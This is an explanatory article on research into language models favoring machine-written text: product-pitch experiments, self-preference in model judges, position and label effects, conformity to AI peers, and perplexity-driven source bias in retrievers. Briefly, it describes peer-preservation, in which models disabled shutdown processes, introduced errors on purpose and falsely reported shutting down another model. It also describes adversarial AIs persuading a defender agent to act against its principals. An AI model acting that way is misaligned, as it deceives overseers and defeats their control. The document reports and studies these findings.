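# Language models' preference for AI-generated content and AI interlocutors

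## What it means for a language model to prefer something

A large language model (LLM) is a computer system trained on very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on LLMs. People at first used LLMs mostly to write, but now also use them to choose and to grade. For example, a model may recommend one of two products, pick papers for a literature review, or score other models' answers.

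Since 2024, several experiments have found that models asked to choose tend to favor AI-written text or AI sources. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, reported that models picked goods with AI-written pitches more often than people did. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, reported that models adopt a group's wrong answer more readily when the group is made up of AI assistants than when it is made up of humans. The two experiments varied different things. Laurito and colleagues did not tell the models who wrote each pitch, so only the prose differed. Soffer and colleagues kept the answers the same and changed the label that attributed each one to an AI assistant or a human participant.

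### Choosing between two options

The usual experiment puts two items in one prompt and asks a model, called the *selector*, to choose one. Laurito and colleagues showed the selector two advertisements for the same product, one from an online shop and one that a model had written from the product's title and a list of its features, and asked which it recommended. The selector answers in ordinary sentences, so the researchers used a second, independent query to identify which item it had picked. Some answers picked neither. In one set of 220 product comparisons, GPT-3.5 gave no usable choice in 44. The researchers left such cases out of the ratio, so the published shares count only comparisons that produced a choice.

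*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that a selector should choose each of two items half the time if it favors neither and has no tendency to pick whichever comes first. The baseline for no preference is therefore a share of 0.50. A share of 0.60 for machine-written pitches means the selector chose them six times in ten, and a rise from 0.60 to 0.65 is a rise of five *share points*.

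The habit of choosing by place in the list is real, though, and it goes by the name *position bias*. When GPT-4 chose between movie plot summaries for Laurito and colleagues, it took the first one 73% of the time. On paper abstracts a Qwen model leaned the other way and took the first only 40% of the time. The standard remedy is to ask twice with the order swapped. That cancels the bias, but at a cost: a selector that always takes the first item now scores exactly 0.50, the same as one that is indifferent. Laurito and colleagues work through a less extreme case. Suppose position decides 80% of the choices, and in the other 20% the selector picks the machine-written item nine times in ten. The measured share is

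0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58,

which looks like a mild taste and hides a strong one.

Researchers handle this in different ways. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), a survey of models as judges, describes recording a tie whenever the two orders give conflicting answers. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, averaged the model's confidence over both orders, and also tried discarding every pair whose winner changed with the order. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, estimated the pull of position as a quantity of its own. In a model of that type, the chance of picking the item in first place is

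P = σ(α + β₁ − β₂),

where β₁ and β₂ are the strengths of the two items, α is the pull of first place, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

How a study treats pairs in which the selector chooses by position can change its main result. Suppose the selector in the example above answers by position in both orders for some pairs and in neither order for the rest. Averaging over all pairs gives 58% for the machine-written item. Discarding the position-driven pairs gives 90%. Recording them as ties gives 80% ties, 18% for the machine-written item and 2% for the other.

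The effect of presentation order varies by model. In Panickssery and colleagues' (2024) summary comparisons, GPT-4 reversed its choice in 25% of cases when the order changed, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) ran the same check on twelve models in seven languages. On average, 64.8% of verdicts stayed the same after the swap, ranging from 31% for a small Qwen model to 87% for Claude Sonnet 4. Stronger models are more consistent, but a study that relies on weak ones can miss a real preference.

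Choosing the machine-written advertisement more than half the time also doesn't establish bias, since that advertisement may simply be better. Laurito and colleagues therefore gave the same pairs to people who did not know who or what had written them, and counted as bias only the amount by which the models' share exceeded the people's. This assumes that real quality can't justify a stronger preference than people show, which is reasonable but fallible, since a model could notice a real merit that people overlook.

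### Grading

A model that scores or ranks other texts is a *judge*. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes pointwise judging, which scores a single text, from pairwise judging, which compares two. Either can use a *rubric*, a written scale that describes what to look for. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), judges rated sets of story ingredients from 1 to 7 on originality, dimensionality, coherence and "tellability". Some researchers use the probability the model gives to each number instead of the score it prints. Panickssery and colleagues take the average weighted by these probabilities, so they would record 4.4 for a judge that puts 60% on a 4 and 40% on a 5.

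A judge scoring a single text can still show position bias, because it has to pick a score from a rubric that lists the scores in some order. Xu and colleagues shuffled the lines of a five-point rubric so that each score appeared equally often in each place. A judge without position bias should then pick each place 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, the model Gemma 3 27B picked the last line 31% of the time and the first line 12%. Across their tests, changing only the order of the rubric changed which candidate ranked first for 15% to 41% of prompts. In judges with this bias, averaging over a handful of random orders removes most of its effect.

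Grades, unlike choices, also depend on how severe the judge is. In Chae and colleagues' data, Mistral Large 3 gave other models' selections an average of 6.02 out of 7, while Claude Opus 4.7 gave them 3.50. Mistral's 5.94 for its own selections is high, but it shows no favor because it is slightly below what Mistral gave the others. To show that a judge favors a source, a researcher has to compare the judge's grades for that source with its grades for others, and then check how other judges grade that source.

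### Preference without feeling

A model's "preference" here means a stable disposition to choose one kind of thing over another, and doesn't imply that the model likes what it chooses. Wang and colleagues use the word this way, setting aside whether AI systems are conscious or feel pleasure. They found, for instance, that models chose the shorter of two versions of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as alphabetical sorting, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. Researchers can record this pattern and use it to make predictions without assuming that sorting bores the model.

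Saying that a model prefers something implies that its choices are stable. If a model picks A over B, B over C and then C over A, its choices form a cycle and the three options can't be ranked. Wang and colleagues measured how often a random set of three items produced such a cycle, and found that more capable models produced fewer cycles. They also made each model carry out the task it had picked, because people often say they want one thing and choose another, and models might do the same. Most experiments on machine-written text record only the stated choice, such as which product the model picks, without acting on it.

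The word "self" needs the same caution. When Panickssery and colleagues write that a model favors its own text, they mean that the same model produced and judged the text. They don't claim that the model has any notion of itself.

### Agents, defenders and adversaries

An *agent* is a language model with tools and some freedom to use them in sequence. In one of Wang and colleagues' settings, each model could run commands, search the web and open pages for up to ten turns without human intervention. A purchasing agent similarly reads offers, writes to sellers and places an order, and other people's agents can write back to it.

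A *defender AI* is an AI system that acts for people and may face attempts by hostile AI systems to win it over. One example is a model that checks another model's code for sabotage. An *adversarial AI* is a system that tries to make another AI act against the people it serves. An adversarial AI *turns* a defender when it succeeds.

### Seven things that pass for one bias

A language model has a *preference for machine-written text* if it chooses an item more often when a language model wrote the item's description. For example, an assistant asked for a restaurant might recommend one whose blurb a chatbot polished over an equally good one whose owner wrote her own. The assistant isn't told about the chatbot, so only the prose can influence its choice.

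*Self-preference* is favor toward text from one's own model, beyond what the text's quality and general appeal explain. A student drafts one cover letter with ChatGPT and one with Claude, then asks each which is better, and each picks the letter it drafted. Panickssery and colleagues used just this pattern as evidence. If two models each choose their own text over the other's 60% of the time, the shares add up to more than one, so a quality that both recognize cannot explain both. (One proposed cause, which Xu and colleagues mention, is low *perplexity*: a model finds its own prose unsurprising.)

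A model shows *same-family preference* when it favors other models from the same developer or base model. If a company grades its chatbot with another model from the same developer, the grader may score the chatbot too high. A model that prefers its own responses doesn't necessarily show same-family preference. Mikhailov and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini favored its own responses by 10 points, measured against human annotators and control judges, but marked down those of GPT-4, an older model from the same developer, by 7.

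A *label effect* is a change in judgment caused by a statement of who wrote or said something, when the content stays the same. For example, an assistant might score a plumber's quote differently when the words "drafted by AI" are added at the top. Chae and colleagues labeled the same material either "your own selection" or "another language model", sometimes falsely. All ten judges gave it higher marks when it was labeled as their own selection.

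*Conformity* is giving up one's own answer for the one a group of peers gives. For example, a travel assistant conforms if it has the right platform for a train but changes its answer because several other assistants name a different one. Soffer and colleagues measured this with seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer, counting the trials in which a model switched from the answer it gave alone to theirs. Conformity with AI peers is a distinct finding only if the model yields more to them than to humans who give the same answer.

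*Protection of other models*, or *peer-preservation*, is more about how a model acts than how it evaluates a text. For example, an AI office assistant told to shut down an old scheduling bot might report that it has done so but leave the bot running. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* describes models that disabled shutdown processes and deliberately introduced errors to protect another model, without being told to.

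*Persuadability* is how often an argument changes a model's answer or action. For example, a customer-service bot might refuse a refund, then grant it after the customer writes three more paragraphs. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) separates persuadability from a model's skill at persuading others, which has received more study. In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025) have a persuader argue for a false fact, count how often the listener ends up giving the false answer, and define resistance as one minus that rate. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) found that meaningless padding could persuade a model as well as coherent reasoning did.

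### One purchase, seven predictions

Suppose a public library's purchasing agent runs on a model M and must buy forty chairs. It receives two offers for the same chair at the same price. One was written by a large seller's agent, which also runs on M, and the other by the owner of a small shop. The library's agent buys from the large seller.

On this evidence alone, several of the seven notions could explain the purchase. They come apart when one detail changes.

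| Notion | Change to the case | What it predicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preference for machine-written text | The shop owner has a language model rewrite her pitch | The large seller loses most of its advantage |
| Self-preference | The seller's agent moves from M to an unrelated model that writes equally well | The advantage shrinks, though the pitch is still machine-written |
| Same-family preference | The seller's agent moves to another model from M's developer | The advantage holds up better than with an unrelated model |
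| Label effect | The pitches stay as they are, and a line naming an AI author moves from one to the other | The choice shifts with the line |
| Conformity with AI peers | Seven other purchasing agents report that they chose the large seller | The agent follows them, and would follow seven human buyers less often |
| Protection of other models | The seller's agent mentions that its owner will shut it down if the sale fails | The agent buys to keep it running |
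| Persuadability | The seller's agent claims, falsely, that the shop's chairs fail a fire test | The agent believes it, and might equally believe a human who wrote the same |

More than one row of the table can hold at once, and changing only one detail is harder than it looks in the table. Swapping the seller's model also changes the length and style of the pitch, and probably its quality. That is why Mikhailov and colleagues compare each judge with human annotators and control judges before they claim favoritism.

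The effects in these rows also need different defenses. Removing author labels from incoming messages would stop the label effect but not a preference for machine-written prose. Paraphrasing every pitch into one house style might weaken that preference, but it would not reduce the influence of seven agents that agree with each other.

The chairs so far are identical, so the library loses nothing whichever seller wins. But if the large seller offers a worse chair at a higher price and the library's agent still buys it, the seller's agent has, in a small way, turned the library's agent against the library. The question throughout the research is whether any of the seven makes this easier for an adversarial AI. That depends on whether a defending model gives way to a machine's prose, label, numbers, pleas or arguments when doing so harms the people it works for, and whether a human with the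 same message would succeed as well.

The experiments differ in how directly they test whether a model's preference leads it to choose a worse option. Laurito and colleagues paired two descriptions of the same product, and Chae and colleagues matched their selections for quality before adding labels, so a shift in either study shows what sways a model between equally good options. Soffer and colleagues and Ju and colleagues gave the model something false to accept, so any shift toward it is a mistake. A model that favors machine-written text when the options are equal may still reject a worse product, and testing that requires offering it one.

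## The experiments on machine-written and human-written pitches

Economists and sociologists often test for hiring discrimination by sending employers matched job applications that differ only in a hint about the applicant's background. In a 2007 study, Carlsson and Rooth sent Swedish employers letters that were identical except that some had a Swedish-sounding name and others an Arab-sounding one. Any difference in employers' responses couldn't be due to qualifications, which were the same. Laurito and colleagues based their own study on this one, replacing the employer with a language model and the name with the prose style of a pitch.

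Replacing a person's pitch with a model's changes every sentence, whereas changing the name on a letter leaves the rest of it the same. Laurito and colleagues therefore had to keep the content of the two pitches as similar as they could, and much of the later argument is about whether they succeeded. The pitches were unlabeled, and the researchers didn't test whether the selector could tell which one a model had written.

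### Writing the pitches

For the human-written pitches, Laurito and colleagues took 109 product descriptions from an e-commerce site, 100 abstracts from a collection of scientific papers, and 250 film plot summaries that volunteers had written for Wikipedia. Five models then each wrote a competing version of every item: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, Llama 3.1 70B from Meta, Mixtral 8x22B from Mistral, and Qwen2.5 72B from Alibaba. The same five models later acted as selectors, and each was tested on the versions written by all five. This makes 25 pairings of writer and selector for each kind of item and 75 in all.

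The writing models worked from different material in each experiment. For products, GPT-4 first extracted a plain list of features from the human description, leaving out the sales language. The writing model received this list and the product's title, but not the human description. According to the 2024 draft by Laurito and colleagues, the model was told to write an advertising description that would attract buyers, and the resulting descriptions tended to overstate the product compared with the human ones.

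For papers, the model read the full text with the abstract removed and wrote a new abstract. Without a length limit, the models wrote abstracts two to three times as long as the originals, so the researchers added a limit to the prompt, which the models roughly followed.

For films, the model received only the title and year, so it had to rely on what it had learned about the plot in training. All the films date from before 2013, so the training data probably covered them. Of all the machine-written pitches, the film summaries are still the least certain to match their human-written counterparts in content, because a model can get a plot wrong.

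### Making the choice

The researchers wrote prompts resembling requests a person might make to an assistant. In the product experiment, they told the model that a client wanted a decision and that it had to recommend one listing even if the products were practically identical. In the paper experiment, the model had to pick the one paper that belonged in a literature review. In the film experiment, it had to recommend a film to buy based only on the plot summaries.

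In all three prompts, the question is about the item, not about which text is better written. A selector that recommends a kettle because a model wrote its description is therefore either treating the prose as evidence about the kettle or following a preference unrelated to the client's request. Laurito and colleagues regard both as defects. They concede in their draft that this criticism is weaker for papers, because an abstract is a sample of the paper's writing, while an advertisement is not a sample of the product.

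The researchers used a second query to extract the choice from each answer, and marked the answer invalid if the query found no choice. They rewrote a prompt if more than about half of its answers were invalid. They tolerated invalid-answer rates of up to about 30% and compensated with more texts and comparisons.

### What the models and the people chose

For a human baseline, the researchers recruited 13 research assistants through an online job board, with six working on each kind of item. Each assistant saw a randomized set of pairs and could say they had no preference. The only machine-written pitches they judged were by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so their preferences can be compared directly with the models' only for those pitches.

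| Writer of the machine pitch | Item | People who chose it | Models that chose it | People's share ÷ models' share | Gap in share points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | Products | 36% | 89% | 0.40 | 53 |
| GPT-4 | Papers | 61% | 78% | 0.78 | 17 |
| GPT-4 | Films | 58% | 70% | 0.83 | 12 |
| GPT-3.5 | Products | 29% | 66% | 0.44 | 37 |
| GPT-3.5 | Papers | 49% | 60% | 0.82 | 11 |
| GPT-3.5 | Films | 57% | 56% | 1.01 | −1 |

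The product result is by far the largest, and it holds for all five selectors. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, recalculated the results from the raw counts in the researchers' public code repository to test whether each model favors its own text. Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI engines describe brands, and so has a stake in that question, but the recalculated shares for all 75 pairings match the published ones. The selectors chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time and GPT-3.5's 55% to 76% of the time. Even the selector with the lowest share was 26 points above the people.

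The result is weaker for papers and films because people also preferred GPT-4's abstracts and film summaries to the human-written ones, so much of the models' preference could be a response to quality. For GPT-3.5's film summaries, the gap between the models' and people's preferences disappears, and the one-point reversal is too small to mean anything.

Laurito and colleagues also combined the results of individual pairings into a single p-value for each experiment, the probability of results at least this strong if the selectors had no real preference. The p-value was below 10⁻¹⁶ for products and films and 0.001 for papers, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the models' preference. These p-values don't cover the comparison between models and people, which rests on much less evidence.

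### How good is the human baseline?

Laurito and colleagues treat the rate at which people chose machine-written pitches as the most that quality can justify, and count only the models' excess over that rate as bias. This fails if people are biased toward human-written pitches, as they may have been on products. An indifferent judge would pick the machine-written pitch half the time. On GPT-4's product descriptions, the models were 39 points above that mark and the people 14 points below it. On GPT-3.5's, the models were 16 points above and the people 21 below, so more than half of the gap between them comes from people preferring the sellers' descriptions. The people may have been put off by overstated advertising, which would be a sensible reason to mark it down, or they may simply have disliked the style. The experiment can't distinguish the two, and only the first would make their judgment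 a good standard for the models.

There is some evidence that people favor human text in other settings. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, people and models rated health answers. The odds of a higher rating were 2.65 times as great when a human rater scored a human's answer. When a model scored an answer from its own family, the odds were 1.66 times as great for Gemini and 1.23 times as great for GPT-5. Rating a health answer is a different task from choosing a product, so these figures don't apply to product choices, but they make it hard to assume that human taste is neutral.

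The way undecided answers were counted may also widen the gap between models and people. The models' shares exclude invalid answers, but in the 2024 draft the people's shares include "no preference" answers. In that draft, the human assistants chose GPT-3.5's abstracts in 114 of 249 judgments, or 46%. Excluding the 35 undecided answers raises this to 53%, and the same change raises people's share for GPT-3.5's product descriptions from 29% to 34%. If the final tables follow the draft's rule, excluding undecided answers could shrink the 11-point gap on GPT-3.5's abstracts to a few points. The product gaps are too large to disappear this way.

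The human panel was also small. Six people per experiment can produce a few hundred judgments, but if two of them happen to dislike advertising copy, the average moves a long way. Laurito and colleagues fairly call the human test preliminary and its findings not definitive. The 53-point gap on products would probably persist with a better panel, but a gap of 11 or 12 points might not.

### What position bias hides

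Position bias complicates the models' side of the comparison. In the worked example given earlier, position settles 80% of the choices, the machine-written item wins nine in ten of the rest, and the measured share comes out at 58%. The same arithmetic can run backward. If position decides a fraction d of the items and the selector picks the machine-written text in a fraction t of the others, the measured share is

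s = 0.5d + (1 − d)t,

and therefore

t = 0.5 + (s − 0.5) / (1 − d).

With s = 0.58 and d = 0.8, this gives 0.5 + 0.08/0.2 = 0.90.

The raw counts contain a real case close to this one. When Llama 3.1 70B chose between human product descriptions and its own, it picked its own 63% of the time, and Żatuchin found that order decided its choice for 72% of the products. The formula then gives 0.5 + 0.13/0.28, or about 0.96, so Llama almost always chose its own description for the products where order made no difference. When Llama judged the other writers' product descriptions, order decided only 26% of the items.

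Laurito and colleagues conclude that correcting for position could only strengthen their finding for some models, since the true preference in the example might be as high as 90%. That figure assumes the selector would have preferred the machine-written text just as often on the items where it chose by position. But a selector may well choose by position because it has little preference between the two texts, in which case 90% applies only to the pairs with a clear winner. For a human seller who wants to know how often a machine-written rival will beat her in a randomly ordered list, 58% is the right number in either case.

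GPT-3.5's film summaries were the one case where the models didn't favor the machine-written text more than people did, and position bias probably isn't masking a large preference there. In the 27 runs that recorded which item came first, position decided a median of 40% of the items. Applying that figure to the film summaries raises the share of the models' choices that went to GPT-3.5's versions from 56% to 60%, compared with 57% for people.

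Some of the published position figures are inconsistent. The article's text puts GPT-3.5's first-item rate on products at about 69%, but its table for the same experiment lists 46.59%.

GPT-3.5 was also an inconsistent selector. Żatuchin compared three runs in which it judged GPT-4's film summaries with the same prompts. Out of 500 answers per run, 22, 94 and 142 were invalid, and its share for the machine-written summaries was 54%, 66% and 70%. The published preference comes from the third run, but the article's table of position bias lists 22 invalid answers for this pairing, so the table apparently describes the first run. This pairing is the worst case in the data. The median spread between repeated runs of a pairing was 1.2 percentage points.

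The case does show, though, that leaving out invalid answers can change the measured preference. In the third run, 70% of 358 valid answers is about 251 choices of the machine-written summary. Had the 142 invalid answers split evenly, the share would have been 64%. Across all 75 pairings, about 5% of the answers were invalid, and GPT-3.5's film choices account for roughly half of them. The preference on products is still strong without GPT-3.5's film runs.

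### From a preference to discrimination

Laurito and colleagues use "discrimination" narrowly, to mean a pattern of choices that affects people and correlates with who the candidates are but with nothing else that matters to the choice. They suspect a kind of halo effect, in which machine-written prose makes a selector rate whatever it describes more favorably.

A less novel explanation is also possible. Human prose sometimes carries signs of the writer's class, race, gender or nationality, and machine-written prose mostly doesn't, so part of the preference might be ordinary social prejudice triggered by those signs. The authors think both explanations probably contribute, but say their data can't separate them. If social prejudice does contribute, the penalty falls hardest on sellers and applicants who already face it, and they may also be least able to pay for a model's help.

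The paper describes two possible effects of this preference. In the more conservative scenario, models remain assistants, and people have to pay for machine-polished prose to get past them, a cost the paper calls a "gate tax". In the more speculative one, AI agents trade on their own account, and only those agents and the firms that own them have access to the best models. If these agents keep preferring each other's pitches, they may trade mostly with each other, leaving people with fewer partners and worse terms. Early losses could then compound, because a seller who loses sales also has less capital for the next round.

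Economists have long argued over whether this kind of bias can last. Gary Becker's analysis found that under perfect competition the effect of biased employers disappears over time, because a buyer who turns down good offers out of prejudice loses money and unprejudiced rivals gain ground. Later models with market friction or imperfectly rational buyers allow the bias to persist. Becker's mechanism requires rivals who don't share the prejudice, and they may be hard to find here. All five models tended to favor machine-written product descriptions, so a firm that switched from one to another would have avoided little of the bias.

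### Yu's objections and the authors' reply

Two months after the article appeared in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, the journal published a letter about it, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*. In it, Yu (2025) accepts the measurements but questions what they mean. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), who wrote the original article, answered in the same issue with *Reply to Yu et al*.

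Yu first questions the word "identity". The experiment doesn't state who wrote each pitch, so the selectors may be responding to surface features of style that current models happen to favor, without recognizing AI authorship. Yu calls this "style-based overfitting" and contrasts it with true bias toward a group. Kulveit and colleagues mostly agree. They describe identity as a useful frame for the experiment's design and implications, but accept that one could equally say the selectors react to an AI style. They argue that the distinction changes little, because a selector that takes style as evidence of a better product is still making a mistake, and the human seller still loses the sale.

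They are right about the sale, but whether selectors respond to style or to authorship itself matters more for remedies and for risks beyond shopping. If selectors respond to style, a person can win them over by adopting it, and so can a hostile system of any kind. If they respond to authorship, adopting the style helps a person only by hiding who wrote the text. The experiments on unlabeled text can't show which they respond to, although the stated theory behind them, that selectors react to stylistic features associated with the author, fits Yu's version at least as well.

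Yu also suspects that the human texts were worse. Models write fluently and concisely, and a crowdsourced or amateur description may look less polished even when it has the same substance. Yu proposes adding expert-written human texts to the comparison. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the product descriptions and abstracts are typically expert work already, because online sellers often hire professionals and academics put great effort into abstracts. This is convincing for abstracts. For products, it is a generalization about online selling, and it fits poorly with the original article, which describes the product pitches as classified ads by the user base of an e-commerce site. Nobody in the exchange reports who wrote the 109 descriptions.

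The human panel's choices are better evidence against this objection. If the sellers' descriptions had been clumsy, the research assistants should have preferred the machine-written ones, but they chose the sellers' text about two times in three. Some differences in quality remain possible, but anyone who attributes the product gap to polish has to explain why it would affect the five models' choices but not the research assistants'.

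The deepest disagreement is over what counts as a good pitch. Yu suggests that models learn to imitate effective communication, so their preferences might reflect efficiency rather than prejudice. If so, it's unclear whether the remedy is to correct the models or to give more people access to them. Kulveit and colleagues reply that effectiveness depends on the audience. If the audience is human, their panel shows that the models' choices don't match what people respond to. If the audience is other AI systems, the finding means that models communicate with AI agents better than people do, which is the risk the study set out to examine.

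Their answer counts against the idea that the models' preferences are a neutral measure of quality, but, as they acknowledge, it treats the research assistants' opinions as the ground truth. Yu asks for more diverse evaluators and for decisions followed over time, which the panel can't supply. Following decisions would let a buyer check whether the recommended products turned out better. That check isn't possible with two descriptions of the same product, because the client gets the same product either way. Both sides agree that researchers should collect more human judgments and separate the possible causes.

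### Newer models

All five models date from 2023 or 2024, and by October 2026 they were well behind the models then on sale. Searches up to that month found no study that repeats the three experiments on models from 2025 or 2026. The reanalysis of the raw counts included no new models either, so the 89% figure still comes from a small set of old selectors.

There are reasons to expect the number to change in either direction. The selectors' preference for machine-written product descriptions was 23 points higher when GPT-4 wrote them than when GPT-3.5 did, while people's preference was only seven points higher. If that trend continued, better writers would widen the gap between selectors and people. More consistent selectors would also choose by position less often, which tends to move a measured share away from 50%. But two writers from one developer are weak evidence of a trend, and developers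 may have trained later models in ways that weaken the preference. The effect of other selection prompts is also unknown, because Laurito and colleagues tried several prompts for writing the pitches but only one per experiment for choosing between them, and left other wordings to future research.

Studies with related designs give mixed hints. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) makes a similar comparison with résumés, in the hiring setting that inspired the original experiments. The results of *The human-authorship halo* (2025) are harder to reconcile with a general preference for machine-written text. Models chose between a literary passage by a person and one by an AI, and when nothing indicated the author, they picked the AI's passage 49.5% of the time in one version of the experiment and 49.7% in another. Literary passages aren't pitches, and the models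 weren't recommending anything to a client. But a general preference should have shown up to some degree in this experiment, so the even split suggests that the preference depends on the kind of text, as did the drop from products to films in the original experiments.

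## Why a model might favor machine-written text

Models choose machine-written product pitches more often than people do, but that alone doesn't show bias. Laurito and colleagues argue for bias by claiming that both pitches describe the same item, that people show a weaker preference for the machine's version, and that the model must therefore be treating style as evidence about the item or following a preference unrelated to its task. They present this as a presumption that better evidence could overturn, which is wise because each claim has a weakness.

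### Where the argument could fail

A model might favor machine-written text because it contains more information. The models that wrote product pitches worked from a list of features, and a text built from a list tends to mention everything on it, while a human seller may forget a kettle's capacity or assume the photograph shows it. The models that wrote abstracts had the whole paper and could add a result missing from the original abstract. If the machine-written pitch contains more facts, a careful buyer has a reason to prefer it. Counting the facts in each pitch would show whether it does, and the collections are small enough that this wouldn't take long.

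Human choices may be a poor guide to how much of a model's preference quality can justify, and not only because the panel was small. The human rate is too low a limit if models pick up real merits, such as a warranty term, that people skim past. It is too high if polished machine prose also sways people, an effect Laurito and colleagues call "AI charisma". The human rate would then include some undeserved preference, and subtracting it would understate the models' bias. Nobody knows, for instance, how much of people's own preference for GPT-4's abstracts and film summaries was due to the quality of the texts.

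Style can also be fair evidence, as Laurito and colleagues concede for abstracts. But in the experiment, a model wrote the competing abstract afterward, so its clarity was not evidence of how clearly the paper was written, and the selector had no way to detect this. Trusting a clear abstract was sensible when authors wrote their own, but it misleads once anyone can have a model write one.

### Better writing

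The simplest explanation is that models write better. Some of the best evidence on this comes from research on search engines. In *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) mixed human-written passages with machine rewrites of them and found that search systems built on language models ranked the rewrites higher, an effect they named *source bias*. Their design controls content more tightly than the product experiment, because the model rewrote an existing text instead of composing one from notes.

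Annotators who didn't know the sources then compared 50 pairs of scientific abstracts and 50 pairs of Wikipedia passages. By majority vote, the two versions were equally relevant to the search query in 100% of the abstract pairs and 98% of the Wikipedia pairs. On fluency, coherence and density of information, the vote was a draw in 86% and 90% of pairs, respectively, and the rest split almost evenly between the two versions. The annotators were the researchers and their colleagues, and all three agreed in fewer than half of the quality draws on abstracts. Still, their votes could not account for a strong preference for the rewrites.

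Dai and colleagues found a difference that annotators might miss. They converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then used singular value decomposition, which breaks a collection into independent themes and measures the strength of each. The machine rewrites had stronger main themes and weaker minor ones, which the researchers interpret as more focus and less noise. Whether that makes the writing better depends on the reader, who may be searching for details that others consider noise.

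### Familiarity

A model may also favor text that it finds predictable. The usual measure is perplexity, which for a text of n words is

PPL = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ ),

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to word i, given the words before it. (Models actually work with fragments of words, called tokens.) Suppose a model gives the four words of "It boils water quickly" the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. Suppose it gives the words of "Boils quick, mind steam" the probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The product is 1/10,000 and the perplexity is 10, which means that the model was on average as unsure as if it had to pick among ten equally likely words. Some researchers, including Dai and colleagues, report the logarithm instead, which would be about 1.0 and 2.3 here.

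Models tend to pick likely words when they write, and models trained on similar data tend to assign similar probabilities to words. Machine-written text therefore usually has low perplexity even for a model that didn't write it. A preference for low-perplexity text could explain why models favor machine-written text in general, including their own.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for this pattern in models that grade other models. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, in each of which a person had compared two models' answers. For six open models, most of them from 2023, they calculated the difference in perplexity between the two answers, grouped the pairs by the size of that difference, and compared how often the judge and the people picked each answer. Four of the six favored the low-perplexity answer more than people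 did, as did the newer Llama models they added later. In four of the six, the pattern was about the same whether or not one of the answers was the judge's own. The researchers concluded that judges favor their own answers because they favor familiar text.

This early evidence for the familiarity explanation was influential, but it is only a correlation. Low-perplexity answers may also be longer or stick to more common topics, and comparing judges with people removes such differences only if both respond to them equally. The researchers also couldn't obtain perplexity values for GPT-4, which favored its own answers the most of the eight judges they measured. They suspected a different cause after looking at individual GPT-4 verdicts. In one conversation, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 explained that it couldn't see the user's surroundings and then gave a list, while GPT-3.5 just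 gave a list. The human voter preferred the plain list and GPT-4 preferred its own answer, perhaps because that answer matched GPT-4's policy on how to respond.

A better test would change a text's perplexity and hold everything else fixed. Researchers have come closest to that with search engines.

### Source bias and the dispute over perplexity

A neural retriever is the part of a search engine that turns a query and a passage into lists of numbers and scores how well they match. Developers usually start from a small language model such as BERT and train it on queries paired with passages that answer them. Retrievers don't follow instructions or weigh a client's interests, so findings about them may not apply to a chatbot choosing a product for someone. But researchers can retrain them with little compute and see what changes.

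Dai and colleagues measured source bias by comparing how well a retriever did at finding each kind of text in the mixed collection. On the scientific abstracts, a retriever called ANCE put a correct human-written passage first for 15.3% of queries and a correct rewrite first for 24.7%. Their measure divides the difference by the average:

(15.3 − 24.7) / (½ × (15.3 + 24.7)) = −47%,

with a negative number indicating a preference for machine text. Searching each collection separately, ANCE did about equally well on both, so the rewrites weren't much easier to find. BM25, an older method that counts matching words, favored the human text over Llama 2's rewrites and was level when ChatGPT wrote them. BERT gave the rewrites lower perplexity, and Dai and colleagues suggested that this made them easier for neural retrievers to match.

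Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity Trap*, tested the idea by having Llama 2 rewrite the same documents at several temperatures, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. Lower temperatures produced text with lower perplexity, which the retrieval model ANCE scored as more relevant. The correlation between perplexity and relevance score was stronger than −0.8 in all three collections. But high-temperature rewrites can also drift from the original meaning, which would justify a lower score.

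To rule that out, the researchers used a two-stage regression. It first predicts perplexity from whether a person or a model wrote the text, and then predicts the relevance score from that predicted perplexity. With only two kinds of author, the estimated effect comes down to a ratio:

effect = (rewrites' average score − originals' average score) / (rewrites' average perplexity − originals' average perplexity).

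If the rewrites score 2 points higher and have a perplexity 4 points lower, the method estimates that each additional point of perplexity changes the score by −0.5, regardless of what caused the 2-point difference. It assumes that authorship affects the score only through perplexity, which is most of what the researchers wanted to show. Even so, the effect was negative and statistically significant in only 10 of the 18 combinations of retriever and collection.

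Wang and colleagues also used the estimate to correct the scores, which reduced the preference for machine text in most cases and sometimes reversed it. On general web searches, ANCE went from −21, which favors machine text, to +35, which favors human text. This supports their theory less than it appears to, because the correction raises the scores of less predictable texts, most of which were written by people. It would move human text up the ranking even if perplexity did not cause the preference.

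They argue that retrievers come to prefer machine-written text while learning to predict words, before any training on search, and that this source bias is inherent in retrievers of this kind. They support the claim with a proof that, under simplified conditions, improving word prediction and improving retrieval push the model in the same direction. If they are right, a retriever that has had no training on labeled search results should already prefer machine text.

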